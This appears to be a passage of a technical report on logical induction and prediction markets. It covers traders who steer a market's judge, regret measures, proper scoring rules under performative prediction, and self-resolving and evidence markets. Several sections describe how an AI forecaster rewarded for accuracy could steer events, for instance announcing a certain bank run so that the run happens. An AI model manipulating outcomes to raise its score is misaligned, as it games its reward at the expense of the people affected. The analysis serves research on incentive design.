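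An error in the kernel itself would be worse. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel certify a false statement, can yield a certified proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. If a market relied on such a kernel, its judge's output could become inconsistent, and then any prices would satisfy the criterion. Users can guard against this by checking the same proofs with separately written checkers. Replaying a proof from scratch in the kernel helps when the surrounding software is at fault.

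Even a perfect kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 formal problems, including several versions of the same collections, and found 398 defects that a program could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples. In another problem, about a repeating sequence of letters, the formal version assumed that the sequence repeats after N steps and after no smaller number, but didn't exclude zero. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion would have followed immediately.

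When someone repairs a checker or corrects a statement, some results that counted as proven no longer do. A deductive process cannot represent this, because it never removes a sentence. A market that relied on Lean could avoid the problem by trading sentences such as "Lean 4.9.0 accepted this file", which remain true after the repair. Its prices would then predict what the software accepts instead of what is mathematically true.

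## Traders who profit by steering the judge

The judges in the earlier examples reacted to prices, but no trader tried to exploit this. A trader whose shares pay out on one verdict has a reason to bring that verdict about. The logical induction criterion doesn't account for this incentive, because it doesn't include the effects that a trader's own purchases would have had. The numerical examples below, and any argument without a named source, are new derivations.

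### What the test for exploitation leaves out

The test for exploitation values a trader's orders at the prices and reports that occurred. As Garrabrant and colleagues define it, the trader need not have helped set the prices, and its orders, however large, change neither the prices nor the reports.

The self-fulfilling sentence σₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is above 50 cents, shows what this can miss. Suppose a logical inductor prices σₙ at 2 cents on some day and ever closer to zero afterwards. (If the price stayed at 2 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by selling a share a day.) Suppose also that a buyer with real money could raise the price by one cent for every ten shares bought. A logical inductor sets one price per sentence per day, so the buyer pays the raised price for every share.

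| Shares bought | Resulting price | Is σₙ true? | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.03 | No | −$0.30 |
| 100 | $0.12 | No | −$12.00 |
| 480 | $0.50 | No | −$240.00 |
| 490 | $0.51 | Yes | +$240.10 |
| 900 | $0.92 | Yes | +$72.00 |

A small buyer loses money every day. A buyer of 490 shares makes about $240. On later days the price starts near zero, and a buyer can make slightly more by buying 510 shares, which lifts the price to 51 cents. But the test for exploitation counts the 490-share order as a $9.80 loss, because the test keeps the price at 2 cents and the sentence false. The market counts as unexploited, even though a buyer with enough money could profit every day.

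For an ordinary sentence, ignoring a purchase's effect on the price only makes the test stricter. If "1+1=2" costs 50 cents, a real buyer would push the price up and earn less than the profit used in the test. The stricter test suits the criterion, which uses imaginary traders to find errors in prices. The price of σₙ, however, is nearly right at 2 cents because the sentence is false, and the large buyer would profit by making that price wrong.

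### Regret and policy regret

The standard measure of success in online learning, the study of programs that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, has a similar gap. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a player who chooses an action Xₜ in each round t and suffers a loss fₜ, which may depend on all the player's actions so far. They compare the player's expected total loss,

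f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₁, X₂) + … + f_T(X₁, …, X_T),

with the total for the best fixed action y, which can be calculated in two ways:

- *Regret* uses the total of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y). It replaces the action in each round but leaves the earlier actions as they were.
- *Policy regret* uses the total of fₜ(y, …, y). It replays the whole game with y in every round.

If the opponent ignores past actions, regret and policy regret are equal. Otherwise, as Arora and colleagues point out, regret compares the player's result with an impossible one, in which the player plays y but the opponent still reacts to the original actions.

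For example, suppose a trader can pay a judge $20 today for a verdict that brings the trader $70 tomorrow. Paying every day earns about $50 a day, and never paying earns nothing. Yet the trader who pays every day has a regret of $20 a day, because regret is measured against skipping today's payment while still collecting the winnings from yesterday's. The trader who never pays has no regret, but has a policy regret of about $50 a day. No strategy keeps both measures small, because low regret requires almost never paying and low policy regret requires almost always paying. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player without policy regret must also be without regret, and this example shows that this is not always so.

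Exploitation leaves out even more than regret does.

| Measure | Counts the effect on today's outcome | Counts the effect on later outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | No | No |
| Regret | Yes | No |
| Policy regret | Yes | Yes |

If the player is the buyer of σₙ and the action is the number of shares bought, regret includes the $240 that a small buyer misses out on, because the purchase and its effect happen on the same day. If the judge reads yesterday's prices, only policy regret includes the purchase's effect.

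Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Their opponent looks only at the player's first action. If it is a certain action y, the player loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise, the player loses nothing. Suppose the player starts with y half the time and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The player then loses about 500 on average, although it would have lost nothing by sticking to any other action. Its standard regret is zero, because from the second round on, all actions lead to the same loss.

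They also show that a player can learn to do well against an opponent with a limited memory. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds, so that the opponent forgets earlier actions, and learns only from the average loss in each block. Over a million rounds in blocks of 100, with two actions and an opponent who remembers one round, their bound for EXP3, a standard algorithm, is about 0.04 per round.

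If the judge looks only at yesterday's prices, a trader can find out whether steering is profitable by trying it for 100 days and then stopping for 100 days. But a deductive process never withdraws a report. If an early false report blocks later corrections, as with the judge that rejected the right digit of π, the trader cannot learn from later experiments how much the other verdict would have earned.

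### How wealth moves prices in the published algorithm

The traders that Garrabrant and colleagues simulate affect prices, so some of them might gain by steering. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and enters a copy of each with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars, another with 3 dollars and so on. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b).

The copies of the kth trader start with a combined weight of 2^(−k). Once the trader's worst plausible loss reaches L dollars, the copies with budgets up to L have exhausted their budgets and stopped trading, which leaves a combined weight of 2^(−k−L). Each further dollar of plausible loss halves the trader's influence. Gains don't increase the weight, but they let a trader place larger orders without hitting its limits.

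Suppose that, after weighting, a trader who wants to steer the judge buys 10 shares of σₙ at any price up to 90 cents, with the order shrinking linearly to zero at 95 cents. Another trader bets that σₙ is false and sells 4 shares at any price of 5 cents or more, with the order shrinking linearly to zero as the price falls to zero. The orders cancel only at 93 cents, so the algorithm sets that price. At that price σₙ is true, and the steering trader makes 7 cents on each of 4 shares, or 28 cents in total, at the seller's expense. If the steering trader had tried to buy only 2 shares, the orders would have cancelled at 2.5 cents, σₙ would have been false, and the steering trader would have lost 5 cents.

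Large enough orders can therefore decide whether σₙ is true. But the simulated traders' combined gain stays below a dollar, and their budgets cap the losers' total weighted losses at 2 dollars, so no trader's weighted gains can exceed 3 dollars, however long it steers. Once the sellers' budgets run out, traders who have noticed the pattern bid the price up towards a dollar, and buying a true σₙ is no longer profitable.

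The algorithm also doesn't reward steering itself. A trader who buys a single share at 93 cents makes the same 7 cents per share as the one whose order raised the price. Traders keep their influence by betting correctly, whether or not they caused the outcome. Steering can still be worthwhile as part of a larger plan. The budget applies to a trader's total worth, so a trader can accept a loss on one sentence if the trade's effect on the judge brings a bigger gain on another.

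### The Predict-O-Matic argument

A system trained to predict accurately might come to steer events even if nobody designed it to. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a well-known treatment of this worry. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an online index of writing on the subject, lists it along with a 2020 collection of real cases called "Predict-O-Matic Problems". The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

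1. The system's predictions affect what happens.
2. Some predictions lead to outcomes that are easier to predict than others.
3. Training favours whatever earns a high score for accuracy, including an effect on the outcome.
4. The system is capable enough to find predictions that raise its score in this way.

If all four hold, training will tend to produce a system that steers events towards predictable outcomes, whether or not anyone wants those outcomes.

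The usual way to reward accuracy is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects to score highest by reporting its true beliefs. This assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run becomes

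f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The three forecasts that are correct once published are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule. The score is twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it announced.

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
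|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run very likely, so it is only slightly wrong. An honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank a 90% chance of avoiding a run, but it would have scored lower because the outcome would have been less predictable.

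Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic one, there are cases with exactly one correct forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. If the reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability 1 no correct forecast strictly between the extremes maximises the score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating events, and proposed a simple class of rules that does deter them, in a model with audits.

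### How large the error is

The size of the error depends on how strongly the event reacts and on the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p. For a yes-or-no event, if the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error is

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p),

where f′ is the slope of the reaction, and G′ and G″ are the slope and curvature of G. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for any number of outcomes. With the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the forecaster exaggerates in whichever direction it already leans, provided that a higher forecast makes the event more likely.

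Suppose the probability of an event is 64% plus a fifth of the forecast. The only correct forecast is 80%, but the quadratic rule gives the highest expected score to a forecast of 90%, which makes the actual probability 82%. Let G(p) be the expected score for a correct forecast of p. A rule reduces the error if its G has more curvature relative to its slope. If G(p) is e^(10p), the highest-scoring forecast is 82.5% and the actual probability is 80.5%. But a correct forecast of 90% then has an expected score about 3,000 times that of a correct forecast of 10%, so a forecaster that could make either one correct would have an even stronger reason to make the event likely.

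Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the forecast that scores best as close as desired to a correct one if the forecaster's influence is bounded. No rule can do this with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

### Training that takes outcomes as given

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson give reasons to doubt the third premise. They consider an AI system that adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs about the outcome but ignores how changing the forecast would change the outcome. In machine learning, an operation called a *stop-gradient* has this effect by making training treat part of a calculation as fixed. Learning from historical data might have the same result, since a forecast made now cannot change the past.

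Such a system has a reason to change its forecast unless the forecast is correct. In the bank example, suppose it repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the forecast led to. A forecast that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually approaches 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and approaches 90%. The system never has a reason to prefer the false forecast of 100%. But the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive, and the training doesn't take into account which result is better.

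The protection depends on how the system is trained. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a method that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the highest scores would again reward steering. A search over training methods that kept the highest-scoring ones could also reward steering, even if each method treated outcomes as fixed. They think the safest forecasts are about things the system can't influence.

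Their version of no-regret learning also treats the probabilities that result from the system's own forecasts as given. Under some technical conditions, average regret vanishes if and only if the average forecasting error does. A system could satisfy this while switching back and forth between the bank's correct forecasts. Like the test for exploitation, this measure requires accuracy but doesn't account for whether a different forecast would have led to a better outcome.

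Treutlein and Hudson also consider a simple prediction market that publishes the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by capital, and scores each trader on its own forecast. The next table applies the quadratic rule to the event whose probability is 64% plus a fifth of the published forecast. The traders in this example have equal capital and all give the same forecast.

| Number of traders | Forecast | Actual probability |
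|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 80.0% |

A trader with 1% of the capital gains almost nothing by trying to shift the outcome, so it does best by predicting it. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if every trader is small enough, the market's forecast is nearly correct in equilibrium. One large trader can make the published average wrong, even though the small traders still predict the outcome accurately.

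The test for exploitation treats every trader as if it had no capital. This approximation works well in a market of many small traders but poorly when a single trader can raise a price past the judge's threshold.

### Testing a choice by making it

A criterion that accounts for a trader's effect must judge the trader's choices by what happens when the trader makes them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, sets such a standard for agents that face a sequence of decisions. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that accurately predict high rewards.

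One such hypothesis might recommend buying 490 shares of σₙ and promise a gain of $240. To test it, the agent has to place the order, which raises the price, makes σₙ true and produces the promised gain. The test for exploitation counts the same order as a loss because it values each share at 2 cents.

Testing only helps if the agent gets repeated chances to influence the outcome. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who reacts to the first action forever. An agent that starts badly against this opponent would find that every hypothesis does equally poorly in later tests. It might meet the standard without ever learning what it lost through its first action.

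### When changing a verdict pays

In an ordinary betting market, traders can influence a verdict by means other than trading. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the verdict is yes, the verdict would otherwise be no, and someone can change it for C dollars. Buying N shares at price p and changing the verdict then yields

N·(1 − p) − C.

A trader who buys 1,000 shares at 20 cents each and spends 300 dollars steering the judge pays 500 dollars in total, receives 1,000 dollars and gains 500. At that price and cost, the plan is profitable with more than 375 shares. If the attempt might fail and the money is spent either way, buying 1,000 shares is profitable on average only if the attempt succeeds more than half the time.

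A trader who already owns the shares can accept a lower chance of success. The 200 dollars are already spent, so spending another 300 dollars to collect 1,000 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%.

Whoever sold the shares loses 1,000 dollars if the verdict changes, so they have just as much reason to protect it. If only a few people hold the shares on each side, the result may depend on which side can influence the judge more cheaply. If a thousand people own one share each, none of them would spend 300 dollars to change the verdict, even though they would gain from it as a group.

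The plan also requires that other traders not expect the verdict to change, because if they do, they bid the price up. At 80 cents a share, buying 1,000 shares would earn 200 dollars, less than the 300 dollars it costs to change the verdict.

If the judge reports sentences that cost at least 50 cents the day before, a trader can change a verdict just by buying shares in a sentence until its price reaches 50 cents. Those same shares pay out when the judge reports the sentence, provided that earlier reports don't block the verdict.

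### Voters with a stake in Polymarket disputes

Polymarket, an online prediction market, leaves disputed bets to an outside service called UMA. Holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on which side was right, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter holds. Nothing stops holders from voting on disputes they have bet on.

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of one year's votes. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest token accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

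One bettor, Garrick Wilhelm of British Columbia, staked $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, Wilhelm disagreed, and the decision went to UMA's voters, with millions of dollars at stake. Checking the news could not settle the dispute because it was about what the contract meant. This ambiguity makes it easier to steer the vote, since a voter can defend either verdict.

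These figures show that some voters had a conflict of interest, but not that their votes ever changed a result. Showing that would require evidence that they favoured their own side more often than other voters did, and that their votes were decisive. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that the foundation had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote.

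UMA fines those who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct outcome. This works if voters expect each other to vote for the correct outcome. But if they expect the majority to vote for the wrong one, the fine gives them a reason to do the same, and their votes confirm the expectation, much as a high price makes σₙ true. A group with more than half the votes could avoid the fine by voting together. If its members had bet on the wrong outcome, they could profit by voting for it, and the honest minority would pay the fine.

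## Treating the judge as one more trader

A voter who settles a dispute after betting on it is both judge and trader. Logical induction's judge can also be seen as a trader with unlimited money who spends it to make prices correct, not to profit. The theory then needs no separate judge, but who has the money matters a great deal. The numerical examples below and the arguments about judges that follow prices are new derivations.

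### Settling a bet by buying it out

Suppose Ann buys a share of φ for 40 cents from Ben, who doesn't own one. Ben has sold *short*, which means he keeps the 40 cents but must supply a share later. If the judge reports φ, Ben owes Ann a dollar. A rich enough trader could produce the same result by offering to buy or sell any number of shares of φ at a dollar each. Ann sells her share to this trader and is 60 cents ahead. Ben buys a share from the trader to meet his obligation and is 60 cents behind. The trader has bought and sold one share at the same price, so it breaks even.

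If φ is false, the trader offers shares at any price above zero. Ann's share becomes worthless and Ben keeps his 40 cents.

A trader can also do this partially. In standard Bayesian reasoning, evidence is an observation that raises the probability of some statement to 100%. Radical probabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows evidence that moves a probability only part of the way. In a market, a trader could push a price only to 70 cents, or could push it towards a dollar on a limited budget. Ordinary purchases already work like this. Someone who buys at 40 cents is predicting a higher price, and the purchase is also some evidence that yesterday's price of 30 cents was too low.

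How far a trader can push a price depends on how much money is on the other side. Suppose short sellers must keep a dollar in reserve for each share they owe, since a share can never cost more than that. Buyers spend M dollars in total, and short sellers commit N dollars of their own. At price p the buyers can afford M/p shares. A seller receives p dollars for each share and adds 1 − p to complete the reserve, so the sellers can supply N/(1 − p) shares. The two numbers are equal when

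p = M/(M + N).

For example, with 70 cents of buying money and 30 cents of selling money, the price is 70 cents. The table shows the price when a judge buys φ against short sellers who have one dollar in total.

| Judge's money | Price of φ |
|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 |
| $9 | $0.90 |
| $99 | $0.99 |
| $999 | $0.999 |
| Unlimited | $1.00 |

A trader can hold any price below a dollar with a finite amount of money. An announcement from outside the market is therefore a convenient way to represent a trader with that much money.

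Prices alone don't replace everything the judge's reports did. In an earlier example, a trader bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, and the report "φ or ψ" guaranteed a profit by ruling out the worlds where both are false. If the judge instead buys "φ or ψ" at a dollar, that doesn't help a trader who holds φ and ψ separately. The market also needs a rule that lets traders swap one share each of φ and ψ for one share each of "φ or ψ" and "φ and ψ", since the two pairs are worth the same in every world. The trader can then sell ten shares of "φ or ψ" to the judge for $10, which is $5 more than the original shares cost, and keep the ten shares of "φ and ψ".

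Another such rule exchanges a share of φ and a share of "not φ" for a dollar. If the shares cost 50 and 45 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents and exchange them for a dollar. Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of a dollar. The swap rules therefore determine which logic the prices follow. In a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, the two prices need not add up to a dollar.

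### When unlimited money is safe

Although the usual judge is a trader with unlimited money, it doesn't flood the market with cash, because it never reverses a decision. Once it has settled φ, it buys and sells φ at the same price forever, so it only passes money from the losers to the winners.

A judge that keeps reversing itself puts large amounts of money into the market. Suppose it buys and sells shares of φ at one dollar on odd days and one cent on even days. A trader with one dollar can buy 100 shares on an even day and sell them for 100 dollars the next day. If the trader keeps reinvesting everything, it has a million dollars after three rounds, all from the judge.

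Other traders seem as safe as the usual judge. One might follow Occam's razor and keep the price of a simply stated sentence at 5 cents or more. Another might hold a price at 50 cents forever. Neither has to meet logical induction's standard of unexploitability, which no fixed set of prices meets. A weaker condition should be enough to make it safe for a trader to have unlimited wealth, and this report derives the one below.

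Suppose the unlimited trader chooses a floor and a ceiling each day, buys any number of shares at the floor and sells any number at the ceiling. It is safe if and only if some single price c lies between the floor and the ceiling on every day. If such a price exists, the trader's total worth, with shares valued at c, never falls, because it never pays more than c for a share or sells one for less. Otherwise, the floor on one day is above the ceiling on another, so others can buy from the trader at the low ceiling and sell to it at the high floor, in either order, and profit on every share.

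| Unlimited trader | Floor and ceiling | Price within the range every day |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reports φ and keeps to it | $0 and $1 before the report, both $1 after | $1 |
| Trader who supports φ at 5 cents | $0.05 and $1 | Any from $0.05 to $1 |
| Trader who fixes φ at 50 cents | Both $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Judge that alternates | Both $1, then both $0.01 | None |
| Judge that copies the market's verdict and keeps to it | $0 and $1 before the verdict, both $0 or both $1 after | $0 or $1, depending on the verdict |

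The judge in the last row passes, although its verdicts depend on prices. Suppose φ is false and costs 10 cents, and the judge will report it as true if its price reaches 50 cents. Some traders push the price up to 50 cents by buying 1,000 shares at 50 cents each. The judge then buys their shares for 1,000 dollars, so they gain 500 dollars. The judge loses nothing, because the people who sold those shares short have to buy them back at a dollar each. These short sellers lose 500 dollars even though they were right about φ.

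The condition protects the judge's money, which also keeps the market from being flooded with cash, but it doesn't protect traders who are right when the judge is wrong. The judge's unlimited wealth makes their position worse, because they can't push the price back down. If the judge had only as much money as they did, they could at least hold the price at 50 cents.

Two unlimited traders may each be safe alone but not together. If one supports φ at 5 cents and the other reports that φ is false, the first will buy any number of shares from the second and lose 5 cents on each. The two are safe together only if some price falls within both their ranges. The Occam trader can therefore coexist with an ordinary judge only if the trader has a limited budget or the judge never refutes a sentence the trader supports.

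A trader who supports several sentences also has to keep the prices of those sentences consistent. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, and a trader with unlimited money supports each at 60 cents. Anyone can sell it one share of each for $1.20 in total and will owe at most $1 later, for a sure gain of at least 20 cents per pair. This is a Dutch book, and it can be any size because the trader's money is unlimited.

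### Traders who produce true contracts

Another proposal removes the judge by letting traders profit directly from proofs. A contract on a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Anyone may create contracts on the axioms for free, and traders can convert contracts by single steps of logic.

For example, a trader may convert a contract on φ and a contract on "φ implies ψ" into a contract on ψ. This is safe for the market because the new contract pays only if ψ is true. In that case "φ implies ψ" is true too, so the contracts the trader gives up would have paid at least as much.

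A trader who has a proof of ψ can create contracts on ψ for free by following the proof from the axioms, one conversion at a time. If others doubt ψ and will pay 30 cents for a contract on it, the trader can keep creating and selling contracts until the price falls to zero. The proof passes through the market, which processes each conversion, but other traders don't see it.

This would solve the problem of the judge that ignores low-priced sentences. That judge never checked a provable sentence priced at 5 cents, so a trader who knew it was true could not profit without risk. With prices turned around, a contract on the sentence costs 95 cents, and a trader who has run the program can create contracts for free and sell them at that price. Prices still influence which proofs people look for, but more usefully, because traders now have the most reason to look where the market is most mistaken.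 Proving a sentence the market rates 5% likely earns up to 95 cents per contract, while proving one it rates 99% likely earns at most a cent.

Someone who can keep a proof secret may prefer to wait until more people bet against the sentence before revealing it. Waiting carries little risk if nobody else is likely to find a proof soon.

The market still depends on its list of axioms and conversion steps, and whoever can change the list has the judge's old power. If the axioms contradict each other, traders can create contracts on both φ and "not φ" for free. Exactly one of the two should pay a dollar, so whoever backs the contracts loses a dollar on each pair, and the operator would notice very quickly. When an ordinary deductive process reports a contradiction, nobody loses money, because every market then passes the test for exploitation.

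Provers could also work in several markets at once. Traders who buy a contract where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive would keep its prices nearly equal, so the markets would behave like one. This makes a central source of proofs unnecessary, but mistakes can spread. If one market accepts a false axiom and the others honour its contracts, traders can create worthless contracts there and sell them everywhere else.

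### What grounds a market without proofs

The market picture can also describe how people reason about philosophy, with each intuition or argument treated as a trader with limited money. An intuition that some action is wrong counts against a theory that recommends it, much as a judge's report counts against a price. But the intuition might be mistaken, so other intuitions and arguments can outweigh it.

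One objection is that only the intuitions people started with would ground conclusions in philosophy, whereas proofs ground them in mathematics. People with different intuitions would then reach different conclusions, even about questions that seem to have objective answers. A reader commenting on *how to not do decision theory backwards*, an online essay about philosophical method, makes a similar objection to *reflective equilibrium*, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The reader argues that because people's intuitions differ, the method seems to imply that no theory of how to make decisions is objectively right. The reader thinks this might be true but doesn't want a method to assume it.

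The objection has a precise counterpart in markets. Suppose there is no judge, and traders' shares are valued at today's prices. If the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, nobody gains or loses anything by trading it. The same is true of any other constant price, so a market's prices can be wrong even if no trader can exploit it.

Connecting two such markets doesn't help. Suppose supporters of a theory have $80 in one community and opponents have $20, so the price is 80 cents. In a richer community, supporters have $200 and opponents have $800, so the price is 20 cents. If the two communities trade with each other, supporters have $280 of the total $1,100 and the common price is about 25 cents. The communities now agree, but their common price is close to the richer community's only because that community had more money.

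One could reply that mathematics also depends on trust from outside the market. People give a proof checker the final say because they already trust it, so philosophy differs only in how far they trust its sources. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticise logical induction on similar grounds, because it takes a formal theory as given without explaining why anyone should believe it. They would prefer the explanation to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market.

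This makes mathematics look less special, but it doesn't explain why philosophers should converge. People who disagree about a theorem can usually agree on whether a given proof of it is valid. It is much less clear what would play the role of a proof for people who disagree about consciousness.

Another reply is that a claim can be priced through its connections to other claims. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will settle it directly, but it is linked to claims that can be checked, such as that evidence against Bob will turn up, or that office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. They call a market that prices claims this way an ambitious open problem. Such a market would help with philosophical claims that have observable consequences, but two theories of rational choice may predict the same observations and still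 recommend different actions.

*how to not do decision theory backwards* argues that some intuitions deserve less weight than others. In its opening example, a clever friend plays a dice game at a casino because playing feels right, then adjusts the odds to justify the choice. According to the essay, philosophers do something similar when they choose a theory because it gives the verdict they want. A verdict is only a claim that there are decisive reasons for an action, so any justification has to come from those reasons.

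Most people feel that they shouldn't pay a stranger who offers a minuscule chance of a utopia in exchange for some money. A limit on how valuable any outcome can be would explain this feeling. According to the essay, the limit should be convincing for its own sake, for example because a utopia isn't a trillion times better than saving one life. The feeling about the stranger can prompt someone to consider the limit but doesn't justify it.

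The essay allows that a strong feeling might also predict reasons nobody has yet put into words. The feeling then needs a track record, like any other forecast, and the author hasn't seen anyone provide one. In market terms, such an intuition has to make money before it gets much influence. But it can only make money if something else settles its bets, and people may also disagree about which reasons are convincing for their own sake.

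### Settling a claim by playing a game

Some markets are designed to settle bets without anyone declaring the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a game adapted from one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Each sentence has a Verifier, who wins a dollar if the game ends in a true statement, and a Falsifier, who wins a dollar if it ends in a false one.

If the sentence has the form "there is a number with some property", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers and claims that at least one of them has the property. If it has the form "every number has some property", the Falsifier names a finite set and the Verifier has to defend the claim for every number in it. Each move removes one "there is" or "every", until only a calculation remains.

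The sentence "there is a number x that is at least as large as every number y" is false, but a market that checked only the numbers up to t on day t would count it as true every day, because x = t is at least as large as every number checked. In the game, if the Verifier names 1,000, the Falsifier answers with 1,001 and wins.

A share of a sentence lets its owner play as the Verifier in one game, and a share of its negation lets its owner play as the Falsifier. The market sets prices at which traders together buy as many shares of the sentence as of its negation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can exploit these prices and that every price converges. The sentence's price converges to a dollar if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable strategy for the Falsifier, and to zero if the Falsifier has such a strategy against the Verifier.

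This gives a stronger result than logical induction for a program that runs forever but that Peano arithmetic cannot prove runs forever. A logical inductor keeps the price of "this program never halts" below a dollar. In the game, the Falsifier has to name a step at which the program halts. No such step exists, so the Verifier wins without doing anything, and the theorem implies that the price converges to a dollar.

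Players may pass while they work out a move, and the published definition gives no deadline. A Falsifier with no winning move could pass forever and the Verifier would never collect, so the proof seems to need opponents who eventually move. But a deadline would be unfair to a Falsifier who needs longer to find a real counterexample. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention a better arrangement for claims that can only be refuted, such as "Bob is immortal". The owner of a share receives a dollar immediately and returns it if Bob dies.

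There are also true sentences whose price converges to a limit that the theorem does not determine. For example, every program has a number n such that it either halts within n steps or never halts. After the Falsifier chooses a program, the Verifier must name a suitable n. A computable strategy that always succeeded would solve the halting problem, because it would show how long to wait before concluding that a program runs forever. The Falsifier has no strategy that always wins either, because for any program it chooses, some large enough n works.

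The game still needs an outside process to do part of the judge's work, which is settling the final calculations. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that this process eventually answers all of them and never changes an answer. Opponents who want to win do the rest of the judge's work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that if one side's moves take much more computing power to find, the imbalance could distort prices in a real market.

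Splitting a bet into separate games makes it harder to manipulate. A single corrupt verdict can pay out on 1,000 shares at once, but to win 1,000 separate games dishonestly, a trader would have to persuade the opponent in each game to lose a dollar on purpose.

### Paying forecasters by the last forecast

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, describe an earlier design by Srinivasan and co-authors that never needs an outcome. In this self-resolving market, participants announce forecasts one after another, and after each one the market ends with a fixed probability. It then pays the earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. If the final forecast is r, someone who announced q receives a score of

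r·log(q) + (1 − r)·log(1 − q),

which is highest when q equals r. According to Hossain and colleagues, honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

In such an equilibrium, later forecasters who report honestly take the judge's place. Suppose someone's evidence supports a forecast of 70%. The table gives their scores for announcing 70% or 90%.

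| Final forecast | Score for announcing 70% | Score for announcing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.61 | −0.76 |
| 90% | −0.44 | −0.33 |

The market rewards honest forecasts if the final forecaster is likely to be honest too. If everyone expects the market to end at 90% whatever the evidence shows, an earlier forecaster does better by announcing 90%. The random ending makes it harder to target the last forecaster, because nobody knows who that will be. But a group that expects to make most of the later forecasts could still coordinate on a false forecast, much as UMA's voters could.

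### Letting traders submit the evidence

Hossain and colleagues propose settling the market with evidence instead of another forecast. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task. Traders submit forecasts, test questions with answers, or both. Once the market has collected K questions, it scores each model by the fraction it got right and chooses the winner at random, using a softmax rule that favours higher scores. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the rule favours them.

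The randomness limits what traders can gain by withholding evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that if a trader holds m pieces of evidence, withholding some of them changes the trader's own probabilities for which model wins by a total of at most m/(τK) across all models. The table shows the effect of the temperature τ for a trader with 50 questions when K is 1,000, one model answers 80% of the questions and its only rival answers 60%.

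| Temperature τ | Chance that the better model wins | Most that withholding can change that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 25 percentage points |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | The theorem gives no useful limit |

At a high temperature, withholding evidence has little effect on which model wins, but the evidence also has little effect. At τ = 1, a model that answered every question would win only 73% of the time against a rival that answered none. Hossain and colleagues accept this because whoever set up the market can ignore the random winner and use the collected questions to compare the models directly.

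Traders are paid for improving on the previous forecast and for adding useful evidence. A trader's payment is

β′·log(q′) − β·log(q),

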